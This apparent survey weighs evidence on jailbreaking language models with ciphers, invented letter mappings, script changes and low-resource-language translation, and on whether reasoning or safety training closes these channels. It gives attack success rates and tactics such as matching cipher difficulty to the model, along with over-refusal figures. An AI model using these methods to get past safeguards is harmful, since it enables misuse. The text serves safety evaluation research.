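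The researchers then varied the difficulty for the two cheapest models, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, using 35 requests and six tries each. With easy mappings, the models understood the requests and often refused. As the mappings became harder, refusals fell to zero. Harmful answers peaked at medium difficulty, then fell because the models could no longer learn the mapping and produced gibberish.

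Huang and colleagues support the overload explanation by pointing out that harder mappings also lowered the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Decoding clearly interfered with the models' other work. But mismatched generalization would produce the same rise and fall, because the harder mappings were also stranger. A mapping that changes only a few letters leaves text that still looks like English, which refusal training covers. Changing more letters makes the text less like anything in that training, until the model can't read it at all.

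In the Claude, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 families, the attack success rate peaked higher on the more capable model, which also kept more of its MMLU score at that peak. On Gemini models, the rate kept rising as the mappings became easier, with no turning point. Overload does not easily explain this, since an easier mapping should leave more capacity for refusing.

The paper's abstract concludes that these attacks jailbreak more capable models "more severely". The full HarmBench results don't consistently show this. GPT-4o was jailbroken less often than GPT-4o-mini despite slightly more attempts, and Claude 3 Opus less often than Claude 3 Haiku with the same number of attempts. The conclusion depends mostly on a comparison of peak jailbreak rates, which used only 35 requests, so a single request changed the rate by almost three percentage points.

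### Encodings that were already public

The combined result for the 11 known encodings, which included Base64, Morse code and the Caesar cipher, is more useful for judging whether old jailbreak channels close. A request counted as a success if any of the 11 worked. The success rate roughly halved across the three Claude models, from 39.7% to 20.9%, but nearly doubled from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-4o.

The overload explanation predicts the fall among Claude models if the stronger models read the encodings easily. Better refusal training could also have caused the fall, since all 11 attacks were in the research literature and Anthropic could have trained against them. The version dates of Haiku and Opus are only a week apart, which left little time for new defensive work between them. This slightly favours overload, although a developer can train two models differently at the same time.

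For the GPT models, the most likely reason is that GPT-4o-mini could read less of the encoded text than GPT-4o. Maskey and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini exactly decoded 58% of harmless texts in a Caesar cipher and 56% in Morse code, compared with 90% and 86% for GPT-4o. If that is the reason, the same public encodings were becoming less effective as jailbreak channels in one company's models and more effective in another's. A combined rate does not show which of the 11 encodings were responsible. One of them was the CipherChat condition without an actual cipher, so some of the successes may have involved no decoding.

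A developer can also close a channel by retraining a deployed model. Other researchers had reported a 94% success rate for an automated plain-language jailbreak on an early release of GPT-4o. Huang and colleagues measured 34% on the August 2024 release, which they describe as having stronger safety tuning. The test conditions may have differed, but such a large drop between releases of the same model is hard to attribute to a change in how well it understands requests.

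None of these channels closed completely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still gave a harmful answer to about 67 of the 320 requests (20.9%) through at least one encoding that anyone could look up.

### Decoding success against attack success

*When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability* (Handa, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used 50 harmful requests to measure how often four models decoded a request and, separately, how often they gave a harmful answer. GPT-4o decoded well-known encodings almost perfectly but seldom complied. It decoded all the Base64 requests and gave harmful answers to 10%. When each letter was shifted thirteen places in the alphabet, it decoded 98% and gave harmful answers to 24%. For leetspeak, which swaps letters for similar-looking digits and symbols, it decoded 92% and gave harmful answers to 24%.

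GPT-4o decoded two less familiar schemes, one of which the researchers had invented, about as easily, with scores of 94% and 98%. It gave harmful answers to 40% of the requests in each scheme, compared with 24% in the more familiar one. Refusal was weaker on the unfamiliar schemes even though decoding accuracy was similar, which favours mismatched generalization. The evidence is thin, since the difference is between 12 and 20 harmful answers out of 50 requests, and schemes with equal decoding scores may still take different amounts of effort to decode.

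All four models could read the invented scheme, with decoding rates between 82% and 98%. The rate of harmful answers was 40% for GPT-4o, 54% for Llama 3.1 70B, 66% for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 88% for Llama 3.1 8B. Handa and colleagues note that when two models decode about equally well, the bigger one tends to be safer. Once all the models can read an encoding, weaker models are no longer protected by failing to understand it, and the stronger model may refuse more.

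A good part of the Llama results has nothing to do with ciphers. Handa and colleagues added to each request a sentence that nudged the model towards an unsafe answer. With that sentence and no encoding, the 70B model gave harmful answers to 48% of requests and the 8B model to 66%, compared with 8% for Gemini and none for GPT-4o. The 8B model decoded only 6% of the leetspeak requests, but GPT-4o-mini, the only judge, marked its answers as harmful 72% of the time. Huang and colleagues had found that a language model judging without human checks wrongly marks many answers as harmful.

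When the researchers put one cipher on top of another, the highest success rate against GPT-4o rose from 40% to 78%. It fell against each of the other models, dropping from 66% to 32% for Gemini. Only GPT-4o could consistently read the double encodings. The researchers concluded that an attacker has to match the complexity of a cipher to the model, which agrees with the rise and fall that Huang and colleagues found.

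### Looking only at requests the model understood

In *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024) labelled 382 test cases from eight models by hand, recording whether the model had understood the request and whether it had given harmful help. When the whole attack arrived in one message, the share of requests understood ranged from 25% for GPT-3.5 to 93.5% for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B.

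Single-message attacks succeeded 21.0% of the time overall and 28.7% of the time among requests that the model understood. For attacks spread over several messages, the rates were 24.1% and 36.1%. Some increase was inevitable, because a model rarely gives harmful help with a request it misunderstands, so excluding those requests raises the rate. The increase is less informative than the fact that around two thirds of the requests counted as understood still did not succeed.

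The labelling rules limit what the data can show because they counted every refusal as understanding. A model that refused a message because it looked odd, without decoding it, was grouped with one that decoded the message and refused because of its contents. This makes understanding look more common than it was and probably lowers the success rate among understood requests. It also means the data can't be used to test whether understanding leads to refusal.

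In the study, requests sent in a single message succeeded about as often when the model had to reply in a Caesar cipher (20.2%) as when it could reply in plain text (21.7%). Among only the requests the model understood, success was 38.6% with the cipher and 22.9% with plain text. This gap appeared because the cipher produced more garbled answers and fewer recognisable refusals, so fewer requests counted as understood. Gibbs and colleagues suggest that better models will understand more such requests and that this could become a safety problem.

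In Bin Safi's multiple-choice test, a refusal did not count as understanding. The models were more likely to refuse requests whose meaning they could identify, but they still refused only 18.0% of them, compared with 8.1% of the rest. After allowing for differences between models and ways of writing, the odds of a refusal were 2.44 times higher when the model could identify the meaning.

Across the ten models in that study, those better at using their understanding of Arabizi to reply sensibly to harmless requests also refused more of the harmful ones (*r* = 0.96). This suggests that more capable models will refuse some of the harmful requests that now get garbled replies. Ten varied models are too few to establish a general rule, and Bin Safi presents the correlation as descriptive.

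Maskey and colleagues asked models only to decode texts, and interpreted their lower accuracy on harmful instructions as an effect of safety training. Averaged over four ciphers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of exact decoding fell from 71% to 46% on harmful instructions, while GPT-4o's fell only from 48% to 42%.

Refusal explains only part of the drop in Claude's exact matches. On the Caesar cipher, Claude's word-overlap score fell along with its exact matches, from 1.00 to 0.65, as it would if Claude had declined about a third of the texts. On Atbash, exact matches fell by a similar amount, from 90% to 58%, but word overlap fell only from 0.98 to 0.89. Claude had decoded most of those texts nearly correctly, so small errors or changes of wording must account for much of the drop on Atbash.

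### Whether reasoning restores refusal

A reasoning model can write out the decoded request before it answers, which should help under either account. The request is then in plain English, which refusal training covers, and the model can judge the request after decoding it instead of doing both at once.

In an example from OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), a user sent o1 a request encoded by shifting each letter thirteen places, with instructions to answer without showing the decoded text. In its reasoning, o1 decoded the message, identified the user's attempt to trick it, and compared the request with OpenAI's rules. It then refused.

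OpenAI had trained the model to do this. It first trained a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data. It then showed a model its safety rules alongside test prompts and collected answers whose reasoning cited those rules. It trained on these answers with the rules removed from the prompt, so that the model had to recall them. Finally, it used reinforcement learning to reward responses that a second model, which could see the rules, judged good. OpenAI reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o while refusing fewer harmless requests, and that the training carried over well to unfamiliar situations. The cipher example is a single case that the company chose to publish.

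*Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) provides more independent support. It reports complete bypasses of the models' safety training with reasoning switched off, the setting used for its experiments. With reasoning on, the models decoded the instructions into plain English and drafted their replies in English, and the attack no longer got past that training. Since the same model can refuse in one mode and comply in the other, testers need to try an encoding in both.

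*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites work in which OpenAI's o1 models became more robust when given more computation for reasoning, though only in a few settings. Reasoning does not guarantee refusal. In *Three Minds, One Legend* (2025), researchers put 1,583 harmful requests into ciphers, and 1,287 (81.3%) succeeded at least once against o4-mini, a later OpenAI reasoning model. Of the 1,583 requests, 469 (29.6%) succeeded with three or more different ciphers. The 81.3% counts any success over repeated attempts, so it is a poor measure of how often o4-mini refused a given message.

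In the same study, when the researchers changed the test so that Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the requests easier to decode, the model gave more harmful answers, by as much as 10 to 20%. If overload were the cause, the model should have refused more often once decoding took less effort, unless the original requests were so hard that it often failed to read them. Some were that hard, so the result weakens the overload explanation but doesn't rule it out.

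Stronger evidence for a kind of overload comes from plain-text prompts. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) had reasoning models work through long harmless puzzles before dealing with a harmful request, which made the models less likely to refuse. In open models, as the reasoning grew longer, the internal signal associated with refusal weakened and their attention to the harmful part of the prompt decreased. This mechanism differs somewhat from the shortage of computation per step that Huang and colleagues proposed, because the problem was the amount of other material in the model's reasoning. It implies that a long letter-by-letter decoding might itself weaken refusal, but the study did not test that.

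It is also unclear how much reasoning contributes to the decision to refuse. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, trained activation probes on four open reasoning models with up to about 20 billion parameters. The probes used the model's internal state at the first token of reasoning to predict whether it would finally refuse, and scored 0.84 to 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The outcome rarely changed after the first fifth of the reasoning. Turning reasoning on left the usual outcome the same for 70% to 97% of prompts, and no model improved on harmful and harmless requests together.

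Those prompts came from general safety benchmarks, so applying the result to ciphers requires a further inference. If a model can read an encoding directly, it may detect the harm before it starts to reason. If it has to decode the text letter by letter, it can't identify the request until its reasoning is underway. To refuse because of the content, it would then have to switch to a refusal partway through its reasoning, which Ri and colleagues seldom observed.

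Some models recognise the harm and comply anyway. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) tracked a refusal signal inside reasoning models and found that it dropped abruptly at the end of the reasoning in models with poor safety scores. Phi and Qwen3 models, which had better scores, showed little or no drop. Improving the low-scoring models' ability to decode requests would not fix the problem, because they lose the tendency to refuse after they have recognised the request.

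Training can strengthen a model's refusal of requests it has to work out, but it can also make the model refuse harmless requests more often. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested this with harmful aims that a model had to piece together from fragments of text, which is similar to decoding because the request is never stated openly. Two versions of a small reasoning model with extra safety training still gave unsafe responses 18% and 45% of the time. The original model refused 1.6% of a set of harmless prompts, while the two versions with extra training refused 41.2% and 36.4%.

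## Rare languages and scripts as a test case

In 2026, researchers used newer models to repeat a well-known 2023 test of harmful requests in rare languages. Comparing the two rounds gives an idea of how jailbreak channels change over three years.

A *low-resource language* is one with little text available for training models. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) classifies languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Languages with a share above 1% are high-resource, those between 0.1% and 1% are medium-resource, and those below 0.1% are low-resource. Bengali is low-resource by this measure, although about 285 million people speak it as a first language.

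### How models learn languages with little text

Models learn most of what they know about a language from pretraining text, which is very scarce for some languages. According to *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026), Afrikaans and Swahili each make up 0.0095% of Common Crawl, or about one page in 10,000. IsiZulu makes up 0.0011%, and isiXhosa makes up 0.0007%, or about one page in 140,000.

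A model can make up for some of this shortage by transferring what it knows from related languages.

| Language | Sentence |
|---|---|
| English | The library opens at nine. |
| Dutch | De bibliotheek gaat om negen uur open. |
| Afrikaans | Die biblioteek maak om nege-uur oop. |
| Swahili | Maktaba hufunguliwa saa tatu asubuhi. |

A model that has read a lot of Dutch can work out most of the Afrikaans sentence. Dutch doesn't help with the Swahili one, although a model that knows Arabic may recognise *maktaba*, an Arabic loanword. Machine translation shows a similar difference. Marx and Dunaiski used Google Translate to translate English prompts into Afrikaans and back, and the result scored 0.67 for word overlap with the original, on a scale from 0 to 1. Swahili scored 0.52, even though it has the same share of the web. Afrikaans's close relationship to Dutch and English probably explains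 much of the difference.

A user can also put a grammar book and a word list in the prompt so that the model learns the language in context. This resembles learning an invented cipher from examples, but a language has conventions that a word list doesn't cover. The Swahili sentence literally means that the library opens at "hour three in the morning", because Swahili speakers count the hours from about six o'clock. A model relying on a dictionary would get the time wrong by six hours. Translated example sentences can teach such conventions if they happen to include them.

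Safety studies seldom measure comprehension directly, but some count answers that suggest the model did not understand the language. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) did this in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* for 50,400 answers per language from xAI's Grok models. They found signs of incomprehension in 4.0% of answers to Javanese requests, 1.8% for Swahili, 0.7% for Bengali and 0.6% for English. The English figure is probably mostly labelling error, so the Bengali figure is effectively zero. For GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, the rate was 0.32% in Javanese and zero in the other languages.

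These models therefore seem to understand all three languages well enough to respond to most requests. But the check counted every refusal as a sign of understanding, as did the labels that Gibbs and colleagues used. It also doesn't show how comprehension grows with model size, or how well models handle much rarer languages.

### GPT-4 and ChatGPT in 2023

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, used Google Translate to translate 520 harmful requests into twelve languages. They sent the translations to GPT-4 without any jailbreak wording and translated the answers back into English. Human annotators then labelled each answer as harmful, a refusal or unclear. The last column of the table gives the percentage of answers that were harmful, excluding the unclear ones.

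| Language | Harmful | Refusal | Unclear | Harmful, excluding unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 53% | 17% | 30% | 76% |
| Scottish Gaelic | 43% | 45% | 12% | 49% |
| Hmong | 29% | 5% | 67% | 86% |
| Guaraní | 16% | 18% | 66% | 47% |
| Bengali | 13% | 81% | 6% | 14% |
| English | 1% | 99% | 0% | 1% |

The study is best known for a 79% success rate in low-resource languages. A request counted as a success if it worked in any of the first four languages in the table. Measured the same way, the rate was 22% for four medium-resource languages and 11% for four high-resource ones.

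GPT-4 gave a smaller share of harmful answers in Hmong than in Zulu because many of its Hmong answers were unclear. It refused only 5% of the Hmong requests, and most of its clear answers were harmful. In some of the unclear answers, it repeated phrases or misread a key word, such as taking a computer script for a theatre script. In others it only named the language or translated the request into English, so an unclear answer doesn't always mean that the model failed to read the text.

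The same version of GPT-4 gave harmful answers to only 0.2% of requests in Base64. Wei and colleagues had measured much higher rates on GPT-4 earlier in 2023, with a different set of requests. Yong and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have added defences against attacks that were already public. If so, the company had blocked most attacks in a well-known encoding while requests in Zulu still worked about half the time.

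Deng and colleagues built MultiJail, the test that researchers later repeated. It contains 315 harmful requests in English, which native speakers translated into nine other languages. The table shows the share of unsafe answers from GPT-4 and from ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5.

| Model | English | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.6% | 4.3% | 11.3% | 14.9% |
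| GPT-4 | 1.0% | 3.6% | 4.1% | 10.2% |

For both models, the rate in low-resource languages was about three times the rate in high-resource ones. But the low-resource group contained only Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, and ChatGPT's average depended heavily on Bengali, where its rate was 28.3%. Its average in the other two languages was about 8%, below the medium-resource figure. GPT-4's average depended less on Bengali, where its rate was 12.7%, compared with an average of about 9% in the other two.

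The study also suggests that a model can be safer when it doesn't fully understand a jailbreak prompt. When the researchers put a public English jailbreak prompt before the translated requests, ChatGPT gave unsafe answers 80.9% of the time. When they translated the jailbreak prompt as well, the rate fell to 58.7%, with the largest drop in low-resource languages. Deng and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT could not fully understand the translated instructions.

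A small amount of training narrowed the gap. Deng and colleagues had ChatGPT generate and translate training examples, then fine-tuned it on 500 examples across ten languages. Only 30% of these, or about 15 per language, dealt with harmful requests. Unsafe answers to the plain translated requests fell from 10.2% to 4.0%. They trained and tested in the same languages, so the result doesn't show whether the improvement would carry over to others. Using a larger share of safety examples made the model safer but lowered its scores on general tests.

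### The same test on newer models

In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) repeated MultiJail on 13 models, most released in 2025 or 2026, and collected 81,900 prompt-response pairs. On average, 24.5% of answers were unsafe in low-resource languages and 22.2% in high-resource ones, a difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.24).

The table gives the gap for each model in percentage points. A positive number means more unsafe answers in low-resource languages.

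| Model | Gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +17.4 |
| EXAONE 3.5 7.8B | +9.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +8.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +2.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.3 |
| o4-mini | −0.5 |
| Llama 4 | −1.1 |
| Kimi K2 | −1.5 |
| Qwen 3 | −1.5 |

All the OpenAI and Anthropic models had gaps of less than one point. The paper makes the same claim for Google's frontier models, but its figures show a gap of 2.8 points for Gemini 3 Pro. The two models with the largest gaps were small, but size alone doesn't explain the pattern. Gemma 2, with 9 billion parameters, had almost no gap, while Mistral Large 3, with 675 billion, had a gap of nearly nine points.

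A small gap doesn't mean that a model is safe, because a model that complies with harmful requests equally often in every language has no gap either. The average of 22.2% in high-resource languages is well above the 4.3% that Deng and colleagues measured for ChatGPT in 2023, though the models and the judging differed too much to conclude that safety has worsened. The replication shows that results have become more similar across languages, but it doesn't show that harmful answers have become rarer.

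MultiJail covers only three low-resource languages, each with tens of millions of speakers or more, so its results may not hold for Hmong or Guaraní. It has also been public since 2023, and developers could have trained against it.

Marx and Dunaiski extended the evidence to isiZulu, isiXhosa and Afrikaans. They tested seven commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, on the 47 MultiJail requests that Google Translate had handled best. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time, with rates of 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Swahili. English had the lowest rate for every model, but the overall effect of language on harmful answers was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.089). Simply translating a request no longer works well against these models, although 47 requests are too few to rule out a modest gap between languages.

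Lee and colleagues' main experiment compared English with Korean, which MultiJail classes as medium-resource. When 14 models received short, direct requests, the closed models complied less often in Korean than in English, by 4.5 points on average. The five large general-purpose open models complied more often in Korean, by 6.0 points. These open models are among the strongest available and probably read Korean well, so understanding the language was not enough to make them refuse as often as they did in English. This fits mismatched generalization better than computational overload, since a model that reads a language easily should have enough capacity left to refuse.

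The results changed when the requests were wrapped in elaborate jailbreak prompts. Harm scores were then about 10 points lower in Korean than in English, averaged over all 14 models, and the open models also did better in Korean. Lee and colleagues think this is partly because red-teamers had refined the prompts in English against American models, and translation made them less effective. Some models were also more cautious in Korean, refusing up to about twice as many harmless requests. A tester who used only the wrapped prompts would have concluded that the open models were safer in Korean, the opposite of what direct requests showed.

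### Models that are least safe in English

Zhang and colleagues also tested 16 closed models from five developers on MultiJail. They ran most of the models at several levels of output randomness, which gave 61 configurations, and collected ten answers to each request. English was the least safe of the ten languages for 22 of the 61 configurations. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek configurations and two of the five Claude configurations. When each model is counted once, at a single setting, English was the least safe for 6 of the 16 models.

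Much of the overall pattern comes from Grok, which gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. The rates were 35.4% and 18.8% without reasoning, and 10.0% and 6.8% with reasoning. DeepSeek's single model gave unsafe answers about 3% of the time overall, so its differences between languages are small in absolute terms.

Such a reversal could occur if the models answered the English requests but didn't understand the others. The Grok audit makes this unlikely. Excluding answers that showed incomprehension changed the rates by less than one point and left English at least six points above Javanese, Swahili and Bengali. The researchers also read 300 pairs of prompts and answers from the configurations that were least safe in English. The English answers typically complied in detail, while those in low-resource languages were short refusals.

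Another possibility is that requests written in English lose some of their force in translation. Zhang and colleagues doubt this, because they found a similar reversal in 22 of 53 configurations on XSafety, a test translated by a different method. That result weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out, since both tests rely on translation. The researchers suggest that developers may have balanced helpfulness and safety differently, but they can't explain the mechanism.

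Average rates can also hide a weakness in rare languages when an attacker can retry. When a request was in a low-resource language, models were more likely to refuse it on some of ten tries and answer it on others. Suppose a model always answers 10% of harmful requests in English and never answers the rest. An attacker who tries each request ten times still succeeds with 10% of them. If the same model has an independent 10% chance of answering any harmful request on each try in a rare language, the average rate is the same, but the attacker succeeds with about 65% of requests. Real models fall between these extremes.

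### Small open models and changes of script

The gap remains wide in some small open models. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B with 385 harmful requests in 18 languages. The languages were grouped into four tiers, from high-resource ones such as English and Spanish in Tier 1 to Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guaraní and Javanese in Tier 4. The requests were altered in four ways, including plain translation, mixing languages and changing the script.

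With plain translation, attacks on Llama succeeded about 8% of the time in Tier 1 and more than 70% of the time in Tiers 3 and 4. The success rate reached 100% for Llama in Yoruba, and 96% for Qwen and 95% for Aya in Swahili. All three models changed most between Tier 2, which includes Arabic and Korean, and Tier 3, which includes Hindi and Swahili. Llama mostly refused in 75% of the combinations of language and alteration in Tier 2, but in 31% of those in Tier 3.

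Ifebi and colleagues interpret this as a threshold in the models' refusal mechanism. But each tier contains only four languages, and sorting every combination into mostly refusing or mostly complying can make a gradual decline look like a sudden drop. Some rates were in between, such as 48% for Hindi on Llama under one alteration.

The larger problem is that the study counts any answer that is not a refusal as a success. A filter removed very short answers and those in an unexpected language, but an answer that changed the subject or just translated the request into English could still count. The *Minionese* figures therefore measure how often models failed to refuse. The rate of useful harmful answers could be far lower, as it was when Nguyen and colleagues tested open models in low-resource languages.

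The MultiJail repetition also tested Llama 3.1 8B and found a gap of 17.4 points between low- and high-resource languages, compared with more than 60 points between the highest and lowest tiers in *Minionese*. The languages and requests differed, but the scoring probably explains a good part of the difference, because Lee and colleagues counted unsafe answers instead of non-refusals.

Changing the script sharply reduced refusals. When Ifebi and colleagues converted Korean requests to Latin letters, Llama failed to refuse 99% of them and Aya 98%. Llama's rates for Chinese and Hindi were 97% and 99%. These figures may include many off-topic answers, because refusals also fell sharply in Bin Safi's results for Arabizi, but few of the answers were on topic.

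Yoruba and Scottish Gaelic already use Latin letters, so converting them to Latin letters should change little apart from accents. Yet jailbreak success rates against Qwen fell from 75% and 90% under plain translation to zero after conversion. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that vulnerability depends on the script, but a fault in how they converted or scored the text could also explain such a large drop from such a small change. The results for Korean, Chinese and Hindi do not depend on this comparison, but other researchers should check them with a stricter judge.

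### How translation distorts the results

Most researchers translate requests by machine because fluent speakers are hard to find and expensive to hire. Translation errors can make a model look either safer or less safe than it is.

Marx and Dunaiski argue that poor translation hides models' weaknesses. In addition to single requests, they tested conversations that approach a harmful goal over several messages. In one version, they sent each model a fixed, machine-translated script. In the other, native speakers corrected the first message and continued the conversation, adapting to the model's replies. The table shows the harmful response rates.

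| Language | Fixed script | Native speakers | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7% | 88.1% | +15.3 |
| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% | +20.0 |
| Swahili | 62.3% | 63.3% | +1.0 |
| isiZulu | 49.1% | 61.7% | +12.7 |
| isiXhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% | +12.3 |

With fixed scripts, isiZulu and isiXhosa looked safest. They also drew more irrelevant or nonsensical answers, which suggests that some of this apparent safety came from failed communication. Native speakers achieved higher jailbreak rates, which Marx and Dunaiski take as confirmation that poor translation was the cause.

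The comparison doesn't isolate translation, however, because the native speakers could also change their approach during the conversation. The success rate in English, which needed no translation, rose by more than the rates in isiZulu or isiXhosa. Individual skill mattered too, as speakers' success rates in isiZulu ranged from 29% to 79%. A cleaner test would have native speakers correct the whole script and then send it unchanged.

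Other results suggest the opposite, that a poorer translation can make a jailbreak more likely to work. Deng and colleagues found slightly more unsafe answers with machine translation (11.2%) than with human translation (10.2%). In *Minionese*, translating a request into Korean, back into English and into Korean again raised Aya's non-refusal rate from 14% to 51%. A clumsy translation can obscure the signs of harm that would trigger a refusal while leaving enough meaning for the model to answer.

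Translation can also turn a harmful request into a harmless one. Zhang and colleagues asked native speakers to rate 945 of MultiJail's translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali. They found problems in 11%, even though Deng and colleagues had used native speakers to translate the requests and a second group to check a sample. In Bengali, a request about hot-wiring a car had become one about warming it up. The judge rated more than half of the models' answers to this version unsafe. If a judge compares the answer with the intended English request, it may record a failure when the model only answered the question it received.

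Across the whole dataset, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in how much less safe a request was in a given language than expected. So bad translations don't explain the general pattern in MultiJail, though they do explain some of its most extreme cases. Testers who study the worst-scoring requests should check the translations first.

Automated judges also make errors. In Lee and colleagues' calibration tests, they usually agreed less with human annotators on Korean answers than on English ones.

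### Telling an opening channel from a closed one

GPT-4's 2023 results in Guaraní and Bengali show why a forecast should consider the share of unclear answers as well as the share of harmful ones. The harmful shares were similar, at 16% in Guaraní and 13% in Bengali. But GPT-4 refused 81% of the Bengali requests and gave unclear answers to only about 6%, so better comprehension of Bengali could have added few harmful answers. In Guaraní, 66% of the answers were unclear. A successor that understood Guaraní better could have answered many of those requests harmfully, or refused them if its safety training carried over.

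To tell these situations apart, testers can send harmless requests in the same language, translated in the same way, and check whether the answers make sense. If they don't, a low rate of harmful answers is weak evidence about how the next model will behave. If the model handles harmless requests well and refuses harmful ones, the low rate is much better evidence of safety. Fluent speakers should check the translations of both the harmless and harmful requests, because a bad translation can lead to the same poor answers as a model's failure to understand the language.

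What closes a channel is less clear. Between 2023 and 2026, developers improved both their models' command of rare languages and their safety training, so the MultiJail repetition can't separate their effects. The fine-tuning experiment on ChatGPT shows that safety training in the relevant languages can be enough. Deng and colleagues also found that SeaLLM-v2, an open model with safety training in Southeast Asian languages, did better in those languages than ChatGPT and GPT-4. Safety training in one language may also help in others. Ifebi and colleagues cite earlier work showing that models use a shared internal signal for refusal across languages, but their own analysis suggests that harmful requests in rare languages often don't trigger it.

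Ciphers may follow a different course from low-resource languages. About 1.2 billion people speak low-resource languages, according to Yong and colleagues, so developers have commercial and ethical reasons to make their models both useful and safe in those languages. Few people need a chatbot that converses in an obscure cipher, so developers have less reason to train for it but can block it more easily. Developers can also work through languages one by one because their number is limited, whereas an attacker can invent a new letter mapping for every message.

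## How much ability a model keeps when working through an encoding

Researchers usually measure the jailbreak tax as a share of what the model can do without the jailbreak:

jailbreak tax = (baseline accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) / baseline accuracy

Cunningham and colleagues tested two jailbreaks that split a request into fragments and had the model disguise its answer. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2%. Under the first jailbreak it scored 32.3%, so the tax, meaning the share of its normal score that it lost, was (74.2 − 32.3) / 74.2, or 56%. Under the second it scored 49%, a tax of 34%. A model that understood nothing would still get about 25% by guessing, so the tax on this test can hardly go above 66%.

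Lost ability is hard to measure on real harmful requests, because only experts can grade the answers and a refusal would look like a loss of ability. In 2024, Souly and colleagues avoided both problems by running 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, an open model whose makers had removed its safety training, and applying the same jailbreaks to harmless exam questions for GPT-4o. Refusals were unlikely in both tests, so a worse answer meant less ability. In both, the jailbreaks best at preventing refusals in other models tended to lower scores the most.

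If a model misreads an encoded question and answers wrongly, the error both lowers its decoding accuracy and raises the tax. A forecaster who multiplies a decoding rate by one minus the tax therefore counts some failures twice.

### Why a high tax helped defenders

An attacker with little expertise can't easily tell which details in a degraded answer are wrong or missing. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argued that effective, publicly known jailbreaks would seldom be available and that, when they were, this difficulty with degraded answers would further reduce the risk.

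Part of the evidence came from a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons, in which graders gave points for specific correct details. Successful jailbreaks averaged 4.8 points across the eight questions, and a model without safeguards averaged 7.0. Some of this gap arose because participants moved on once they had passed a question instead of trying for a higher score.

Anthropic also ran a trial in which 24 people with science backgrounds but no experience in biology had two or three days to write a plan for a hazardous biological task. The group with a jailbroken model did about as well as the group with only internet search, while the group with an unguarded model did significantly better. With eight people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the jailbreak. It also tested only one jailbreak, and Anthropic warned against assuming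 that others would degrade answers as much.

Other safety arguments left the tax out. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) simulates what happens after a jailbreak becomes public, and cautiously assumes that the model then behaves as if it had no safeguards. A year later, Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic recommended that safety cases for the strongest models stop relying on a meaningful tax.

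### An earlier test in which size made no difference

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) named the measure in *The Jailbreak Tax*. They made models refuse harmless maths and biology questions by instructing them to refuse, fine-tuning them to refuse, or rewording the questions, for example by changing a sum about apples to one about bombs. They then applied eight kinds of jailbreak and checked the answers, excluding refusals, against the known solutions.

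The loss of accuracy depended heavily on the jailbreak method. Filling the prompt with examples of a model answering forbidden questions caused almost no loss, while having a second model repeatedly rewrite the prompt reduced accuracy in maths by up to 92%. Jailbreaks that got past refusal equally often could reduce accuracy by very different amounts, so a jailbreak's success rate does not indicate how good the answers are.

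The tax was also about as high for Llama 3.1 405B as for the 8B and 70B versions, which seems to contradict the later results on Claude. But none of the eight methods used a cipher. The closest was translation into Chinese, Serbian or Swahili. The methods with the highest tax reworded the prompt substantially, and even a better model can't recover parts of a question that the rewording drops or distorts. A cipher is reversible, so a model that can decode it recovers the whole question. This may explain why greater ability helps with ciphers when it did not help in the earlier study, though nobody has tested the two kinds of jailbreak on the same models.

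### The tax on newer Claude models

Zhu and colleagues collected their 28 jailbreaks from Anthropic's bug bounty programme, from expert testers including British and American government institutes, and from published research. The nine that did not use ciphers relied on role play, injected instructions or strings of characters optimised by a program.

The researchers tested five Claude models and ran the strongest, Opus 4.6, a second time at maximum reasoning effort. All five benchmarks used multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. For every combination of model, benchmark and jailbreak, they tried ten ways of prompting the model and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. They did the same for the baseline. The table gives the average tax in per cent, calculated from the accuracies in the paper.

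| Model | WMDP Bio | ProtocolQA | VCT Text | Cloning­Scenarios | GPQA Diamond | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 33 | 30 | 32 | 31 | 39 | 33.1 |
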